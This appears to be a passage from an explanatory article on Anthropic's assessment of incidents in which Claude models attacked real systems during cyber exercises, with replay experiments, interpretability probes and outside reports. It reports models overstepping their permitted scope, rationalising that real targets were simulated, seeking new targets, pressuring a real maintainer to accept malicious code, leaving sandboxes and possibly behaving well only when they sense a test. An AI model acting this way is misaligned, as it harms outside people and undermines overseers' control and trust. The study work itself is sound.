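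The July account already contained some evidence against this explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and was not acceptable. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic added that the model went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. But the company was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

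The September assessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added the January intrusion by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It also withdrew its confident claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them only on what the models said.

Anthropic now attributed the intrusions to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the misconfiguration. It defined biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify an action, and recklessness as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

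### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the run. These copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence this way only three times, or in about 1% of the cases analysed. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address whether the system was real in the other 27%.

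The gap is striking, but it doesn't prove bias by itself. The copies were asked directly, while the figures for the run come from the model's unprompted remarks. More importantly, the copies hadn't seen the prompt that ruled out internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret a realistic detail differently from someone without such a reason.

However, that reason should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each observation is three times as likely on the real internet. After five independent observations, it should be only 29% sure. A very good simulation would produce most of the same observations, so the ratio might be only 1.1. Even then, 49 independent observations would bring the probability below one half. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, though many of its observations were not independent,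 and its stated belief became firmer as the run went on.

Anthropic measured this by stopping the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility most often, in about 88% of its answers, shortly after it committed to publishing the package. The share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th action.

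The share later jumped back to about 40%, immediately after the software running the test replaced the long transcript with a summary. Nothing outside the transcript had changed, so the earlier answers must have depended partly on the model's own accumulated text, in which it had repeatedly called the internet simulated.

When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of its answers compared with 13% otherwise. The model may have been holding back a doubt, though an invitation to answer in private may also suggest to a model that there is something to confess.

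When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that its environment was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

Even a 2% chance that the people were real would have been too high to justify going ahead if the model cared much about the harm. Suppose completing the exercise is worth 10 and attacking real people is worth −1,000, the same as crushing an animal in the recycling plant. Going ahead is then worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 at a probability of 5%, and 9.8 − 20 = −10.2 at 2%. Mythos 5 had a partial defence in that exchange, because its next step was only to register an account and it promised to stop if it saw signs of a real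 service. But it had already seen many such signs, and it went on to publish the package.

### What changed its statements and what changed its actions

Anthropic replayed parts of the run to find out what affected Mythos 5's actions, because follow-up questions can show only what a model reports. It cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence, and let Mythos 5 continue for several turns while another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses.

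One of these points came when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. In about 11% of replays with the evidence unedited, it said the target might be real. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as information from genuine security certificates, the figure rose to 88%. But the model acted outside its exercise in about 45% of replays in both conditions. Signs of a simulation also made almost no difference to its actions. In one replay, the model wrote that the package registry looked real or was "a very complete simulation", and that it was proceeding regardless.

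The added signs had much less effect on what the model said about harm than on whether it said the target might be real. When Anthropic asked at the end of the replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers acknowledging that they might rose only from 10% to 17%, and the error bars overlapped. These figures combine replays from two points in the run, so they aren't directly comparable with the 11% and 88%. Still, they suggest that the added signs often led the model to write that the target might be real without persuading it that anyone might get hurt. If so, it is less surprising that its actions stayed the same, and this is weaker evidence than it looks that the model's beliefs about reality didn't control its actions.

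Anthropic added a line to a tool's output that unambiguously described the server as a live machine on the public internet and not a replica. In these replays, the model never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

A model wholly indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to change course just because the server was outside the exercise. But ordinary servers don't announce this, so the model might have taken the added line as a hint from the organisers that the server was off limits. The result therefore shows that the model would give up its plan when the message was clear enough, but is weaker evidence that the model did so out of concern for outsiders.

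A further experiment tested whether the model kept going partly because it was already under way. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still true three turns later, and nothing had cancelled it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. It could also happen because language models generally tend to give recent text more weight. Either way, a warning near the start of a long run may offer little protection by the end.

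### The research model that stopped

The internal research model considered much more seriously whether the internet it could reach was real. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing this after the test environment automatically shut down the model's target. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet, and it took the neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets.

Some of the evidence was mixed. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public store of files was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had judged that only 31% did, while 38% pointed to a simulation and 24% was ambiguous. In replays of this period, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted a problem afterwards. When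 Anthropic suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it agreed at least in part every time, and in 28% of its answers it also changed its mind about whether the internet was real.

Late in the run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped its attack. In July, this had seemed the most reassuring moment in any of the intrusions. Anthropic then replayed the run from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, with different edits:

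| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral text added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Statement in its reasoning that the target was simulated | 0% |
| Statement in its reasoning that the target was real | 100% |

The model stopped in about one replay in eighteen. Its chance of stopping in a longer run depends on whether its decisions are independent. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of having stopped after 120 to 130 actions. But if only 5.5% of runs contain something that makes the model stop, most would continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

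The difference between 0% and 100% shows how much the model's behavior depended on what it wrote about its target. A model that placed no value on outsiders would not have stopped every time its reasoning identified one. But the inserted statement gave the model a conclusion that it usually failed to draw from the evidence. As in the earlier study of the belief-action gap, the model may also have followed the inserted text without believing it.

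Anthropic also ran replays in which the model saw only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In every one, the model left the real targets alone but began to search for other targets that might be simulated. It was looking for a way to continue that it could consider harmless, so it is still likely to mistake another real system for a simulated one.

Giving the model permission to stop worked better. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason, an option the original exercise's prompt hadn't offered. In replays that began just after the model had lost its target, it stopped within four turns every time. In replays that began while it was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns 40% of the time.

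The early version of Opus 4.6 did try to give up. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and recognised that the task was now impossible. But the command for ending the task didn't work, again because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried to end the task seven more times during the run. It never described its environment as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning steps, it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise, and it never questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic has not yet replayed this intrusion, so little is known about what would have changed the model's actions.

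### A real target and an imagined permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the website and the people's accounts were real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the name matched. When Anthropic questioned the model at points throughout the attack, it said that the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it had authorisation in 75%.

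More evidence of reality should make no difference to such a model, and evidence about permission should. The replays bear this out:

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass its protections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
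| A message to the model forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model clearly gave some weight to permission, but it hardly ever checked whether it had any. It brought up who owned the site or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of replays without such notices. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had none. It had the knowledge to reach the right answer but needed a specific question to use it.

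When asked what kind of system it was attacking, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. A one-in-four chance of attacking an unrelated company was also a good reason to ask before going further. As with the other models, we can't tell whether it made this estimate during the attack or only when asked.

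### False belief, biased reasoning or indifference

These results have three possible explanations. The models may have sincerely misjudged their situation, as the July account proposed. They may have reasoned towards whatever conclusion let them continue. Or they may have cared too little about outsiders for the truth to matter to them.

One reason to think the models sincerely held a false belief is that their prompts misinformed them. Another is that, as Anthropic points out, many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption would have been right almost every time during training, but it was wrong here.

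Mythos 5's statements, however, varied in ways that are hard to reconcile with a sincere mistake. Its acknowledgement of possible harm fell as contrary evidence arrived, recovered when the software shortened its transcript, and doubled when it thought it was answering in private. An agent with a self-confirming belief often lacks contrary evidence, but Mythos 5's actions kept producing signs that it was on the real internet, and it kept explaining them away. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although it made more than a day's worth of attempts at other things and a great deal depended on the answer.

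Complete indifference also fits poorly. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when a line of text plainly identified the server as real, and the research model stopped every time it concluded in its reasoning that a target was real. Partial indifference is harder to rule out. Suppose a model values completing the exercise at 10 and harming an outsider at −12. It will go ahead as long as it puts the chance of a real target below about 45%. Such a model would ignore suggestive evidence but respond to an unambiguous statement, as Mythos 5 did.

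Biased reasoning explains more of the details. It explains why a model read the same evidence differently in isolation and during a run, and why it looked for simulated alternatives after a real target had been ruled out. It also explains why the excuses varied. Mythos 5 said that its targets were simulated, Opus 4.7 that it had permission, and the early Opus 4.6 that the machines belonged to the exercise. Each mistake let the model carry on. But we should be cautious about this pattern, because Anthropic was looking for runs in which a model had attacked real systems, so it would not have picked out runs in which a model wrongly concluded that it had to stop.

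Biased reasoning and weak concern for outsiders probably both help explain what Mythos 5 did. A model that cared a great deal about the harm would have had a strong reason to test its convenient conclusion, while one that didn't care at all would not have needed an excuse, unless training had taught it to produce acceptable-looking reasons. Researchers could try to separate the two causes by giving the model a credible probability that the target was real, such as 5%, 20% or 50%, and varying the harm at stake. If the model accepted a figure of 20% and attacked anyway, that would point to weak concern, whereas arguing the figure down first would point to biased reasoning.

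The explanations also imply different fixes. Better information about which systems are real would help a model that is sincerely mistaken. A model that reasons towards convenient conclusions may find a way around that information, as Mythos 5 did in the replays where it looked for another place to publish its package. Such a model would also need training that rewards stopping.

### What the interpretability tools add

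Anthropic also searched the models' activations for doubts they hadn't written down. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in a paragraph of text. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder described the model's activations as containing a sign that something was real. The template lens found signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other sentences. These results suggest that the model may have been less certain than it sounded.

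But the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and an autoencoder can produce false descriptions. A description of something as real also doesn't necessarily mean that the model believes it is. To think about a simulated payment page, a model has to represent what a real one looks like, so traces of "real" may appear in its activations even if it is convinced that the page is fake.

Anthropic also searched the activations for signs of rationalisation. It found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers (about 4%) in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated and its actions harmless. Some of the interpretability tool's descriptions referred to building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out a possible innocent explanation, that the model was writing out an argument for continuing and the tool simply described that text. It considers the interpretability results inconclusive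 on their own.

### Limits of the replays

Anthropic used other language models to grade most outputs and could not check all the grades by hand, so it is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in single percentages. A grader that was too lenient or too strict would probably have affected both the 11% and the 88%, so the rise between them is more reliable than either figure.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. The models often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a pointed question about whether they were connected to the real internet. A replay also starts partway through a run, after the model has read many pages of its own earlier choices. Some of its harmful actions may simply continue those choices, so a fresh run could turn out differently.

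To study new runs, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, it said something was fake. It usually called the whole environment simulated, but in 24% of the harmful runs it accepted that the computers were real and described the people it met as bots or actors.

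This pattern fits any of the explanations in which a model harms others only after finding a reason to consider them unreal. But in these exercises the model was right that they were unreal. If its reasoning was based on real flaws in the simulation, its behaviour is less worrying than it appears from the 82% figure. The program that ran the exercises also tried to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use, so the figure can't serve as an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack real people.

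*Incident Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber test that involved real people. AISI had deliberately allowed access to the open internet, and it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model's reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair". According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

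AISI published a follow-up in October. According to an Italian news report, TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, telling the model that a real person was on the other side did not lower its rate of attack. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the original plan. The model may respond differently to statements about a server and statements about a person, or the statement's wording or position may have mattered. If AISI's result holds up, it strengthens the case for indifference.

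### Newer models and outside review

Anthropic replayed the same moments with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back when it took over from the research model just before that model attacked its neighbours. In the simulated exercises, the newer models took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, always after saying that the environment was fake.

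Changes in training may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic had prepared some training environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. A copy of Mythos 5 trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final version. The final version's training had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments may not account for the whole difference. The test had only 12 scenarios, each run five times per model.

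More recent results are better still, but test awareness again makes them difficult to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by leaving a deliberately weakened enclosure. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real situations harder to predict. Some of the decline could have occurred because Mythos 5.2 learned to recognise this kind of test and behave well in it.

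AI agents have also caused trouble outside such tests. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder through an online form, and that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considers these cases less serious than the intrusions, but they show that a model can involve real institutions in its work without being told to attack anything.

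Nearly all the analysis of the four intrusions so far comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings as of mid-November 2026. METR's other recent work on Anthropic covers different questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on that report and call their review relatively lightweight. METR's November study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can examine it and test Anthropic's interpretation.
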